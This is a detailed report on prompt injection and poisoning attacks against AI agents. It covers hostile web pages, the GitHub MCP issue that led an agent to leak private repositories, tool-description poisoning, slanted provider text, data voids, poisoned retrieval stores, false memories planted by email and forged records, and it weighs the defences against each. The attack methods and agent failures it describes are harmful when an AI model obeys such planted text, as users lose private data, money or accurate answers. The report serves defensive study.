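**Deterring scrapers.** Website owners have long used robots.txt to say which automated visitors they accept, but AI agents don't consistently follow it. Some owners now address the model directly and forbid it to reuse personal details or copyrighted work. Others test whether a visitor is an AI, usually by asking any AI to include a particular word in its reply. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,499 requests of this kind, in places such as job applications, forums and account sign-ups. Another 41 pages contain instructions to do something that would reveal an agent, such as contacting an outside address. Google found a more aggressive deterrent, which lures AI readers to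 a page that never finishes loading.

These instructions count as indirect prompt injection because an agent that obeys them is taking orders from someone other than its user, but many of the page owners have an understandable interest in what happens to their pages. Khodayari and colleagues decline to blame either side and argue for a better standard way to state such preferences. Even Unit 42's report opens with a directive to AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes.

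The most elaborate page in Unit 42's report was a fraudulent ad for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Many advertising systems now use AI to check ads, and this page contained 24 attempts to make such a checker approve it. The scammers hid the same message in many ways, apparently so that at least one copy would get past any security software and reach the model. They labelled these methods in the source code. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported attempt of its kind, and knows of no confirmed case in which one succeeded against a working ad checker.

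The first campaign Zscaler described targeted agents that write software. The fraudsters made a fake documentation page for a Python library and filled it with search terms so that agents looking for help with the library would find it. Text hidden off-screen told the agent that it needed a $3 licence key to fix an error. The page repeated the offer in its structured data, a machine-readable summary normally meant for search engines, which some agents may trust more than ordinary text. Buyers could pay by card or in cryptocurrency, and those who paid in cryptocurrency received a fake key. Paying a small fee for a software key is a plausible step in a programming task, so this request is harder to dismiss than a bare demand for $5,000. Zscaler traced similar websites through ten code repositories belonging to the same account.

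The second campaign used a lookalike address to host a copy of the website of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the copy told language models that it was the official site and should rank first in answers about DeBank.

**Data theft.** Attempts to steal data are the rarest kind of instruction in the academic survey, with 13 found on 10 hosts. Nine target the system prompt and four target other secrets. One of Sewani's cases is a request for a secret key, but it also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking puzzle, so it may be part of a game. The example of data theft that Google published was a site author's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025. Attackers may not have adopted these methods, or may be using them in email and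 private documents, which crawlers can't access.

Destructive text is usually a command to delete files or a database. Unit 42 rates it as critical because it has little information about which attacks work and so grades cases by what the author wanted. It therefore ranks a one-line command to delete an AI's database above the advertising scam. Google considers the deletion commands it found unlikely to succeed and thinks most were pranks or experiments. They could do damage only if the agent reading them had permission to run commands or change a database, and agents with those permissions do read web pages while they work.

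### Pages, readers and victims

Reports on this subject often confuse three quantities: how many pages carry instructions for AI, how many agents read those pages, and how many agents obey the instructions. The surveys measured only the first. Khodayari and colleagues give a minimum number of pages for one archive at one time, and Google reports how the number changed but not what it was at the start.

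No survey counted the agents that read the pages. The affected sites' access logs would show some of these visits, and the companies that run agents could look for them in their own records. The number of agents can't be inferred from the number of pages. Khodayari and colleagues found planted text less often on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, which suggests that the affected pages get fewer visits each. But the fraudsters Zscaler described tried to draw agents to their pages through search results.

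Researchers have measured whether agents obey such instructions only in their own tests. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it on the fake documentation page in a closed environment without real money. The agent paid when it used 4 of the 26 models, two from the Llama family and two from Gemini. For the DeBank copy, Zscaler asked the models which addresses were trustworthy. No model accepted the copy when it could also see the genuine site. Without the genuine site, one model accepted the copy when it appeared among other sources, and a different model accepted it when it appeared alone.

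Andrews's tests show how much the user's wording can matter. Three Claude models in a coding tool ignored planted headers by default, but obeyed them in seven of nine runs when the user's prompt told them to follow the site's directions. A user might innocently write such a prompt, for example when asking an agent to install something by following a web page's instructions.

Published descriptions of the threat often go further than this evidence. Sewani writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but the report doesn't identify an agent that performed one. Zscaler says its results demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", though the payments took place in its sandbox. Help Net Security describes the open web as filling up with traps for agents, but the best available count is one page in 124,000.

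None of these investigations confirmed a loss. The closest evidence of one is that the cryptocurrency wallet named on the fake documentation page had received payments. These were larger than the page requested, however, and Zscaler suggests they came from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the requested amount would not have proved that an agent was fooled, because the page offered the same worthless key to human programmers.

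The lack of confirmed losses is only moderately reassuring. A $3 charge is easy to overlook, and a fooled ad checker leaves no trace except an approved advertisement. The researchers examined web pages, which would not reveal victims. However, security companies have a strong commercial reason to publicise any victims they find, so large losses from public web pages would probably have come to light by now. The companies could easily have missed small or unnoticed losses.

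## The GitHub connector case: hostile text from third-party tools

Agents also read whatever their connected tools return, which often includes text written by strangers. One example is GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. Each project has a repository, which its owner can make public or private. Anyone with an account can report a bug in a public repository by opening an "issue", and an agent connected to GitHub can read those issues for its user. GitHub supplies the connector, a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

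In May 2025 Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, demonstrated that a single GitHub issue could expose a user's private work. The company's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories. The researchers opened an issue containing instructions for AI agents on the public repository. Then, as the account's owner, they asked Claude Desktop, running the new Claude 4 Opus model, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched material from the private repositories and put it in a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository. Anyone could read there about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

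Nothing in this chain malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. GitHub let a stranger open an issue, as it does on most public projects. The server delivered the issue because the agent requested it, and the user's credentials were valid for the private repositories. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server.

The researchers tested one app with one model, and they published one successful run and no success rate. They state that the problem affects any agent using the server, whatever its model. This is best read as a claim that all such agents are exposed to the attack, because the test doesn't show how often a given model would obey a GitHub issue containing hostile instructions.

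By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reported that developers can avoid the leak by checking each action, but the researchers suspect that many choose "always allow". They gave no figures, but few testers refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's later experiment, which makes the suspicion plausible.

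Approval can also fail when the person is paying attention. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial assistant that diagnosed GitHub issues and proposed fixes after a maintainer tagged them. Its developers treated the tag as consent to anything the agent then did. But an issue can contain text that GitHub does not display, so maintainers could approve instructions they had never seen. When an issue's description of an error conflicted with the code, the assistant often relied on the description.

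### One token for public and private work

An access token is a credential that a program uses instead of a password. The GitHub MCP server uses its user's token, and Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that this is how the agent could reach private information. GitHub checks whether the token permits a request, but it can't check whether the user wanted the request or a stranger's issue prompted it.

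The user's task required access to one public repository, but the token also gave access to the private ones. With a token for only the public repository, the model could have followed the instructions in the issue and found nothing private to disclose. It might still have written a bad pull request, but the owner could have closed it. The assistant in EchoLeak, by contrast, needed access to private files to do its job, so removing that access would have made it useless.

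The broad token also meant that a single tool was enough to put the user at risk. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison recognised that the server had all three parts of the lethal trifecta by itself.

### Instructions in a tool's description

Text from an MCP server reaches the model at two points. When the client (the app that runs the agent) connects to the server, it requests a list of the server's tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, its inputs and usually a description of what it does and how to use it. The client puts this list into the context so the model can choose among the tools. Later, when the model calls a tool, the client also adds the result to the context.

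The hostile GitHub issue arrived in a tool result, from a legitimate server relaying text that a stranger wrote. A tool description comes from whoever runs the server, and it can affect the model even if the user never needs that tool. Descriptions are also harder to distrust, because a developer can tell a model to ignore any instructions in an email, but a tool description has to contain some, such as which date format to use.

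Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) reported that a hostile author can use a tool's description to attack the user. The company called this "tool poisoning" and classed it as a form of indirect prompt injection. Its researchers gave the coding agent Cursor a tool that appeared only to add two numbers. The tool's description led the agent to read files containing the user's credentials and pass them to the tool's server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog showed a simplified summary that left out the stolen material.

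In another test, the researchers connected Cursor to two servers, one hostile and one offering a trustworthy email tool. The hostile server's tool description made the agent use the email tool to send messages to the researchers' address, whatever recipient the user had named. The agent didn't need to call the hostile tool. A user reviewing the agent's actions would have seen only calls to the trusted tool, with the wrong address among the inputs.

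Some clients ask users to approve a server's tools when they install it. The server can later send different descriptions under the same tool names, and unless the client compares the new text with the old, the model will act on descriptions that the user never approved. Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull". Software repositories have had the same problem with packages that became harmful in an update after people had come to trust them.

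### When the provider slants its answers

A company that supplies information to an agent may simply want the agent to sell its product, with no interest in stealing anything. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, tested this with agents that make recommendations unprompted. The provider in their study could write only the text attached to its own product. It could not change the product's public facts, see anything about the user or add to the agent's permissions.

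The planted text gave the agent general directions to keep the product in focus, connect it to what the agent knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The agent already had legitimate access to the user's needs and history, so it could write a personal sales pitch that the provider lacked the information to write, without sharing those private details with the provider.

The researchers built 144 test cases from 24 kinds of task, including shopping, travel and choosing software, each with two user profiles and three levels of difficulty. In every case the agent had three options to compare, and the provider's product met the user's core requirements, though it was sometimes the weaker choice. GPT-5 acted as the assistant, and six models took turns playing the user, who made the final decision. The researchers ran every case with both neutral and slanted text in PARE, TGL and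 ProPerSim, three existing test environments for such agents.

| Average over six simulated users | PARE | TGL | ProPerSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent recommended the product, neutral text | 42.9% | 47.5% | 36.0% |
| Agent recommended the product, slanted text | 99.8% | 95.6% | 73.5% |
| User chose the product, neutral text | 9.5% | 15.9% | 27.0% |
| User chose the product, slanted text | 86.9% | 62.8% | 60.6% |
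| Gain in users' choices, in percentage points | 77.4 | 47.0 | 33.7 |

The slanted text increased the product's share in all 18 combinations of environment and simulated user. It worked less well when the product was worse than its rivals, but it still succeeded in some of those cases.

Most of the effect came from connecting the product to the user personally. When GPT-5 also played the user, adding an instruction to make that connection to a bare push for the product raised the share who chose it by 36.1 percentage points in PARE, 16.7 in TGL and 4.9 in ProPerSim. Offers of further help added nothing unless the pitch was already personal. The researchers then showed simulated users 43 matched pairs of proposals from PARE. The users accepted 55.8 per cent of the impersonal proposals and 90.7 per cent of those that correctly tied the product to their needs. More than doubling the length of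 the impersonal pitch raised acceptance only to 60.5 per cent, and users rejected every pitch that described the wrong configuration.

With neutral text, the PARE agent almost never used what it knew about the user when it recommended the product, so the slanted text made it better at recommending things as well as less impartial. The 77.4 points, the largest number in the table, include both effects. In ProPerSim the agent already drew on the user's history, so its 33.7 points are probably a fairer measure of the slant itself.

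Wang and colleagues also ran 25 longer conversations in which the provider wanted something burdensome, such as unpaid work or a recurring commitment. Full approval rose from two users to six (8 to 24 per cent). The agent helped the provider's cause at least once in 92 per cent of the conversations, compared with 32 per cent when the text was clean. All the users were simulated, GPT-5 was more than a year old when the study appeared, and the team tested no defences. The results show what can happen once an agent accepts a provider's directions, but not how often current agents would accept them or real people would be persuaded.

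Limiting the agent's access would help little here, because the agent reads only what it is allowed to read, sends nothing to the provider, and leaves the decision to the user. The agent also cannot refuse to read the provider's text, since a hotel is the natural source for facts about its rooms. It could accept only those facts, in fixed fields such as price and size. This would leave less room for instructions in the provider's text, but would lose anything the fields do not cover.

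### Limiting what the agent can reach

For the GitHub leak, Invariant Labs recommended a rule that lets an agent work with only one repository per session. A program outside the model compares each tool call with earlier ones and blocks any call that names a different repository. The rule would have stopped the demonstration, because the agent had already read the public repository's issues before it opened the private ones. It doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. It must also cover tools such as code search, which can return material from many repositories at once.

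The rule hinders work that crosses repositories, such as updating an app to match a change in a library stored elsewhere. Even within the one repository, a hostile issue could still lead the agent to propose a bad change. Invariant Labs sells a product that enforces such rules, and argues that ordinary token permissions are too rigid.

Narrower tokens are less rigid than that suggests, at least for someone who works on one project at a time. GitHub's newer "fine-grained" tokens can be limited to chosen repositories, and GitHub (2026) advises users in its server documentation to grant only necessary permissions and keep separate tokens for different projects. A token for the Pacman repository alone would have prevented the leak. But users have to create these tokens and switch between them, and a token that covers two projects still allows a leak from one to the other.

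Permissions can also limit the kinds of action an agent can take. In January, GitHub (2026) announced that its server would hide any tool that an older "classic" token does not permit. This removes abilities the user never granted, but a classic token that permits work on private repositories generally permits it on all of them. The server's read-only mode would have helped more, since the agent could not have opened the pull request. But the private text would still have entered the agent's context, and a different connected tool might have sent it out. A read-only agent also cannot submit a fix for a bug it finds.

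Pinning a tool's description means storing a hash, or fingerprint, of the text the user approved and checking the description against it before each use. If one character changes, the hash no longer matches and the client can ask for approval again. Invariant Labs recommended pinning as a defense against rug pulls, and its *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) presented a scanner for hostile and altered descriptions ten days after the original warning. Pinning would not have helped in the GitHub case, because the descriptions were legitimate and the hostile text came in a tool's result. It also doesn't protect a user who approves a hostile description at the outset, and every legitimate update leads to another approval request.

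GitHub has added some protections that are on by default. In August 2025 it began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for passwords and keys (GitHub, 2025). The scan would have missed what Invariant Labs exposed, such as a salary and a plan to move abroad, because that information doesn't look like a password or key. Since December 2025 the server has also removed invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests. That addresses the problem with approval that Eykholt and colleagues found, but the text of the issue in the demonstration was visible.

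### Showing agents only insiders' text

In December, GitHub (2025) announced a more direct defense called Lockdown mode. When a user switches it on, the server checks whether the person who posted each item in a public repository has push access, meaning permission to change the code. If the person who opened an issue doesn't have push access, the server returns an error instead of the issue. It also leaves out comments and reviews from people without push access. Lockdown mode doesn't affect content in private repositories.

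The stranger in the demonstration had no push access, so withholding the issue would have stopped the attack before the model read any of it. The server documentation's list of tools affected by Lockdown mode covers reading a single issue or pull request, along with comments and reviews, but doesn't mention the tool that lists a repository's issues. The agent in the demonstration went through such a list, so anyone relying on Lockdown mode should test what a list returns.

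Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes a small test in August 2026 on GitHub's public repository for its MCP server. With lockdown mode off, the server returned an outsider's issue in full. With it on, the server refused to return that issue, but it also refused to return one by an author who should have had push access. Both refusals came from the same error. The server could not look up anyone's permissions because the tester was not a collaborator on the repository. The test therefore shows that the server withholds content when it cannot check the author, but not that it can tell insiders from outsiders. It also suggests that the mode is of little use for reading other people's projects.

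According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), when several people shared one server over the web, the check used the first person's credentials to look up everyone's permissions. OffSeq lists version 1.1.2 as the fix.

Even when Lockdown mode works, it removes much of the reason for having public issues. The user in the demonstration wanted to know what people had reported, but with the mode on, the agent could have described only reports from the project's own team. GitHub accepts this trade-off in its documentation for automated workflows, which says a project may turn the mode off for jobs such as sorting issues, detecting spam and building public dashboards, provided the workflow has other safeguards.

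Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents automatically on a repository, has a more flexible filter. It ranks content by its author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has accepted it. Merged code ranks highest, followed by content from owners, members and collaborators, then other contributors, and finally unknown accounts. The project sets a minimum, and the filter removes anything below it before the agent sees the results. The default minimum on public repositories is, according to GitHub, the level of owners, members and collaborators, which would have excluded the stranger's issue.

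A maintainer can still let an outsider's bug report through by giving it an approved label. This restores some of what Lockdown mode takes away, but someone has to read the report first. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* acknowledges that the filter trusts a maintainer's account even after an attacker has taken it over. The filter also cannot prevent leaks from one repository to another, because the system records where private data came from but does not yet block its movement. If a hostile issue got past the filter, the project would need a separate limit on which repositories the agent could reach.

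### What MCP requires and what it advises

Developers download MCP's main software kits almost half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), so its rules affect many agents. Forkast reported that in May 2026 the US National Security Agency and Department of Defense warned that adoption had outpaced the necessary safeguards. The current version of the standard dates from 28 July 2026.

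The Model Context Protocol specification for tools requires servers to validate the inputs they receive, control access, limit how often clients can call their tools, and sanitise what they return. It only recommends most of the protections that concern the user. A person should always be able to refuse a tool call. Clients should make clear which tools the model can use, show a call's inputs before sending them, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, and validate results before passing them to the model.

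Showing the inputs in full would have exposed the stolen credentials in the Cursor test, but the recommendations would have helped less in the GitHub case. Claude Desktop already asked for confirmation by default, and an issue written in ordinary English contains nothing that routine sanitising or validation would remove. The July release also tightened the rules for logging in to servers, which prevents some misuse of credentials, but the GitHub server was using a valid token in the way its owner had set up.

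The tools specification doesn't require clients to pin descriptions. It allows a server's list of tools to change, and says that servers offering change notices should send them to subscribed clients. The July version also lets clients store the list for a period that the server suggests. This saves traffic but doesn't pin the descriptions, because the client may accept whatever text the server sends when the period ends. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the new version as moving critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

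Tools can carry annotations, optional labels that describe their behaviour, for example as read-only or destructive. Clients must treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a hostile server could label a harmful tool as harmless. In March the Model Context Protocol (2026) project discussed proposals for further labels that would help a client notice when a session has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The client could then block the riskiest calls or ask the user. GitHub's server can supply all three parts by itself, so with a broad token the client could end up warning the user in almost every session.

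## False information planted in search results, document stores and memory

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website. It ranked reporters by their results at an invented championship in South Dakota, with Germain in first place on seven and a half hot dogs. Some of the reporters were also invented, and the real ones had agreed to be named.

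Germain told Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's Gemini app and its AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, took their text almost word for word from the article. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. The other assistants sometimes included a note that the article might be a joke, so Germain stated in it that it was not satire. Landymore reports in *It’s Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* that this seemed to work.

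The article contained no instructions, so a model that ignored every instruction in a web page could still have repeated its claims. Users had asked who the best hot dog eaters were, and the assistants used the one page that appeared to have an answer.

Google and OpenAI told Germain they already knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo later asked Google the question, the AI Overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT gave a hypothetical ranking of well-known reporters, and dismissed Germain's claim as misleading only after further questions. These answers don't show that either company had fixed the general problem, because the press had explained the hoax by then and an assistant could find the explanation by searching the web.

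### Subjects with only one source

The models had learned nothing about the subject of the hot dog article in training, so they searched the web, where nobody else had written about it. Researchers call this a data void, a search term or question for which the web has little or no reliable material.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested the same weakness more systematically. They set up 56 data voids in five topic areas and published one web page for each. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page influenced or appeared in 31 per cent of the answers. In 28.6 per cent the assistant used the page's content and linked to it, in 1.0 per cent it used the content without a link, and in 1.4 per cent it gave only the link. When an assistant used the content,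 it included a warning 26.8 per cent of the time.

Sceptical questions slightly reduced the planted page's success and led to slightly more warnings. The study was large enough to rule out a big effect from tone or choice of assistant, such as a halving of the odds, but not a small effect.

The 31 per cent applies only to people who already know what to ask about. Guerra and colleagues give the example of an invented children's supplement called Ulvexa. A parent who sees it praised in a forum might ask an assistant whether Ulvexa is safe, and that question falls within the void. The study did not test questions outside the void, such as which supplements are safe.

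A traditional search for Ulvexa would show the parent a short list of unfamiliar sites, which is a warning sign, but the assistant summarises the same sites in a confidently worded paragraph. It may link to them, but Landymore cites a finding that people are 58 per cent less likely to click a link when an AI Overview appears above it.

Commercial uses of this weakness are already common, according to Germain. Examples include a cannabis brand whose false claim that its products had no side effects appeared in AI answers, and a medical product with favourable information from a fake study. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the FBI says an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to pass as a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. No court has yet tested the allegation as reported,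 and a romance fraud involves much more than a search result. Still, the case is closer to a documented loss than anything found in the surveys of planted web instructions.

### Planting a document in a private store

Many agents answer from a private collection of documents, using retrieval of the kind that brought the hostile email into Copilot's context in EchoLeak. To change an answer, a planted document has to be among the passages that the system retrieves for the question, and it then has to persuade the model. If the document can have no effect without being retrieved,

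Pr(planted answer) = Pr(retrieved) × Pr(planted answer | retrieved).

To change a system's answer to a question about pensions, a planted passage must match the question closely enough for the system to retrieve it, and it must also give a false answer.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) was the first attack designed to meet both conditions. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved text.) The researchers picked questions, chose a false answer to each, and added five texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones. The system gave the chosen answer to 97 per cent of the questions, while five earlier attacks each succeeded on less than 70 per cent. The researchers did this without access to the retrieval system's inner workings.

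The system gives the model only the highest-scoring passages. If it fetches five, the five planted texts can fill every place, even though they make up only about two in every million texts in that store.

The researchers tried several defences, including paraphrasing, which is meant to disrupt matches that depend on exact wording, and a check for text that a language model rates as improbable, which is good at catching gibberish. Neither was sufficient, probably because the planted text reads like ordinary prose and is about the right subject. A year later, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) cut the number of planted texts to one per question and still outperformed existing attacks on several sets of questions. Defenders therefore can't rely on spotting a cluster of similar documents to detect an attack.

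Both papers assume that an attacker can add documents to the store. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, object that this is often unrealistic for private or curated collections. The 97 per cent figure is best read as the danger once an attacker has added a document. That is hard to do with a staff handbook that only three people can edit, but an attacker may only need to send a complaint to get a document into a support database that stores customers' messages.

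### One bad read that lasts

An assistant that saves facts and preferences for later sessions can keep a false claim after its source is gone, stored alongside things the user really said. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) identified four channels through which text enters an agent's memory and nine structural weaknesses that let attackers exploit them. The weaknesses lie in the models' capabilities, the design of system prompts and the surrounding architecture, so a better model would remove only some of them.

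Businesses have tried to take advantage of this. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported on links it had found in email traffic over 60 days. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" on company websites. A click opened the user's assistant with a request already typed in, to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Some used ready-made tools marketed as a way to build a website's "presence in AI memory".

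These requests do contain instructions, but the assistant receives them as the user's own message, so marking outside text as untrusted would not help. They leave behind a short note that a certain company is reliable, which looks like any other preference. Microsoft also points out that trust in a website may extend to the comments strangers leave there.

The report counts attempts but doesn't give the number of users who clicked or assistants that saved the note. Microsoft says the results varied between assistants and over time. In several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a poorly chosen supplier is hypothetical.

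*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a hostile email can plant a false memory in personal agents such as OpenClaw. These agents run continuously, keep long-term notes on their users and check email on a schedule. The attacker could send only one email and received no response from the agent. An attempt counted as a full success only if the agent saved the false memory, gave the user no sign that it had done so, and acted on the memory in a later session.

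On 56 test cases, the attack fully succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and 71.4 per cent against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software kit and Sonnet 4.6. It also worked on agents that organise their memory differently. Models were somewhat more resistant to false memories about cybersecurity, which they usually saved but sometimes declined to act on later.

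The researchers tried three published defences, each at a different stage. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text, missed 91.6 per cent of the emails. With Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside data, the agent still saved the false memory in 49.1 per cent of cases. AgentDoG, which audits everything the agent did, missed 93.5 per cent of the attacks on OpenClaw but 40.4 per cent of those on the Claude-based agent. These attacks are hard to catch in an audit because saving a fact from an email is a normal part of a personal agent's job.

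The tests used emails that were already in the inbox, and a spam filter might have stopped some of them. The tests also did not follow the agents over weeks of use, during which a false memory might fade or the agent might merge it with other memories.

### Forged records

Germain's article misled assistants about hot dogs, but not about which website the information came from. Planted data can also mislead an agent about where the data came from, so that the agent mistakes a stranger's text for part of a trusted record. Choi and colleagues call this class of attack agent data injection.

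An ordinary program follows strict rules about where each field of a record begins and ends, so the text of a comment cannot change its author's name. A model infers the structure from how the record looks, so it may mistake part of the comment's text for a new record.

The researchers demonstrated this on products in real use. When three web agents, including Claude in Chrome, summarised product reviews, a review that imitated an agent's list of the buttons on the page could make the agent press the wrong one, such as the button to buy the product. Three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, mistook a stranger's comment for a fix from a project's maintainer and ran the command in it. They also approved a harmful code change without looking at it because its description resembled the result of a completed review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reports.

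Asking the user for permission did not solve the problem. Claude in Chrome asked before it clicked but did not say what it would click. The coding agents repeated the forgery when they explained their reasons, so a user would have read that the maintainer recommended the command.

All six models were vulnerable in a simpler test that asked them to read facts out of records. Forgeries succeeded in 31 to 43 per cent of attempts with one common data format and in 33 to 100 per cent with web page data. Choi and colleagues then gave an agent running GPT-5.2 simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With no added defence, planted instructions succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time and forged data 49.1 per cent. The model had evidently learned to resist planted instructions, but this training did not carry over to forged data.

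Llama Prompt Guard 2, a tool that screens for planted instructions, caught 326 of 935 instructions and none of the 108 forgeries. A second tool, AlignmentCheck, compares the agent's actions with the user's request. It passed 94 of the 108 forgeries and identified the forged data as the reason for concern in only one of the other 14. The agent was still carrying out the user's task, so its actions looked right.

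Some other defences worked better, as the researchers' figures for three of them show.

| Defence | Forgeries that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent (rules on permitted tool calls) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strictest setting (tracks where each value came from) | 0% | 36.5% |

Random codes help because an outsider can't easily forge a field whose name changes each time. OpenAI's browser ChatGPT Atlas labels the parts of a web page this way, and the attack on web agents failed against it. The codes are less useful when the agent processes a whole list. When asked to add up some transactions, the agent included a fake one that lacked the right code. Only the CaMeL defense stopped every forgery, but with it the agent could finish little more than a third of its ordinary work.

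### Ranking sources and counting them

Search engines have always tried to rank reliable pages above junk, and AI search can use the same signals. On 15 May 2026, Google made explicit that its spam policy covers attempts to manipulate AI responses in its search engine, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reported. Sites that break the policy can lose their place in the results.

The search consultant Lily Ray, who had given Germain the tip for the experiment, found that Google's AI Overviews had cut their citations of lists in which a company ranks itself first by 38 per cent. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 83 per cent of AI answers that used such a list left out the company that had written it. An assistant can evidently take facts from a page without accepting its ranking. The remaining lists may also disappear.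 In an interview covered by Schwartz (2026) in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*, Google's John Mueller advised site owners against such tactics because Google's systems would eventually catch them.

Search ranking offers much less protection in a data void, where the search engine has nothing better to put first. A site's standing mattered in tests by Guerra and colleagues, where pages on the more visible sites succeeded 42.3 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent overall. But an attacker can publish on an established site, and some of the most established consist largely of text written by their users. One industry analysis of more than four billion citations found that ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Perplexity cite Reddit, one such site, more than any other domain.

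Another natural safeguard is to accept a claim only when several independent sources agree. Deep-research agents seem well suited to this, since they run many searches before writing a long report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found that the searches are less varied than they look. The researchers gave agents 176 questions in 11 groups of related topics and measured how often the same page came up within a group:

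recurrence of a page = (questions for which the agent retrieved it) ÷ (questions in the group).

In a study of three open research agents, pages that members of the public can write on made up 17 to 23 per cent of everything retrieved. An agent called OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

The researchers tested the effect of one altered page by editing search results before they reached the agent, without changing the real web. They added a sentence or so promoting something fictitious, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin. When the agent received the altered search snippet, it named the planted item in its report 38 to 51 per cent of the time. When it received a full Reddit thread in which the planted text was at most 4 per cent of the words, it did so 30 to 53 per cent of the time. In a separate test on 460 risky questions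 about supplements, altering one page led the agent to recommend a fake compound in 10 per cent of reports.

The researchers did not attack the commercial services from OpenAI and Google because that would have meant posting falsehoods on live websites. They found that 12.1 per cent of the citations in Gemini's research reports went to pages the public can write on. Excluding all such pages stopped the attack on the open agents but made the reports worse, and simple checks for unusual text did not reliably find the planted material.

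An agent that finds several pages making the same claim still has to work out whether they are independent. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take Germain's title with an article about a later contest, but the AI still named Germain as champion. Germain suspects that other pages mentioning the original claim had given it more weight, including the BBC story that called it false. If so, the system was counting mentions regardless of whether they supported the claim. Five texts planted in a document store would likewise agree with one another without being independent.

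A strict rule requiring two independent sources would also leave an assistant unable to answer many reasonable questions. A new restaurant's opening hours, for example, may appear only on its own website. Germain similarly advises users that AI answers are dependable on Plato's main ideas, where many sources agree, but much less so on product recommendations, breaking news and local businesses. Cross-checking therefore works best on topics where AI answers are already dependable.

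### Keeping track of where a claim came from

A provenance label records where information came from, so an agent can treat an email from a stranger differently from a note by its user. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues recommend using these labels for memory, keeping audit logs, separating outside content from memory, and having the user confirm sensitive entries.

If the label is only text in the model's context, a forger can imitate it, as Choi and colleagues did with authors' names in their attacks. A program outside the model can store the label instead, but it has to track the information through every summary and extraction. CaMeL's normal setting was meant to do this but let 23.1 per cent of forgeries through, because a bug dropped the label whenever a model extracted a value from a tool's result. The strict setting tracked the information correctly, with the drawback shown in the table.

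Even a perfect source label wouldn't show whether a claim is true. Germain's article was correctly labeled with the address of Germain's own website. Similarly, checks on an email sender's domain can confirm where a message came from, but the sender can still lie. Labels are most useful for deciding how an agent may use a piece of information. For instance, an agent might quote an unknown website in an answer but never save its claims as the user's preferences.

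To remove false memories that an assistant has already saved, Microsoft advises users to review what it has stored, delete anything they don't recognise, and clear the memory from time to time. This is sensible for an assistant with twenty saved facts on a settings page. But an agent that takes notes for weeks produces far more than anyone will read, and some agents store their notes in databases that people can't easily inspect. Users would also miss a well-chosen false memory in a quick review, because few could say for certain that they never told their assistant they preferred a particular bank.

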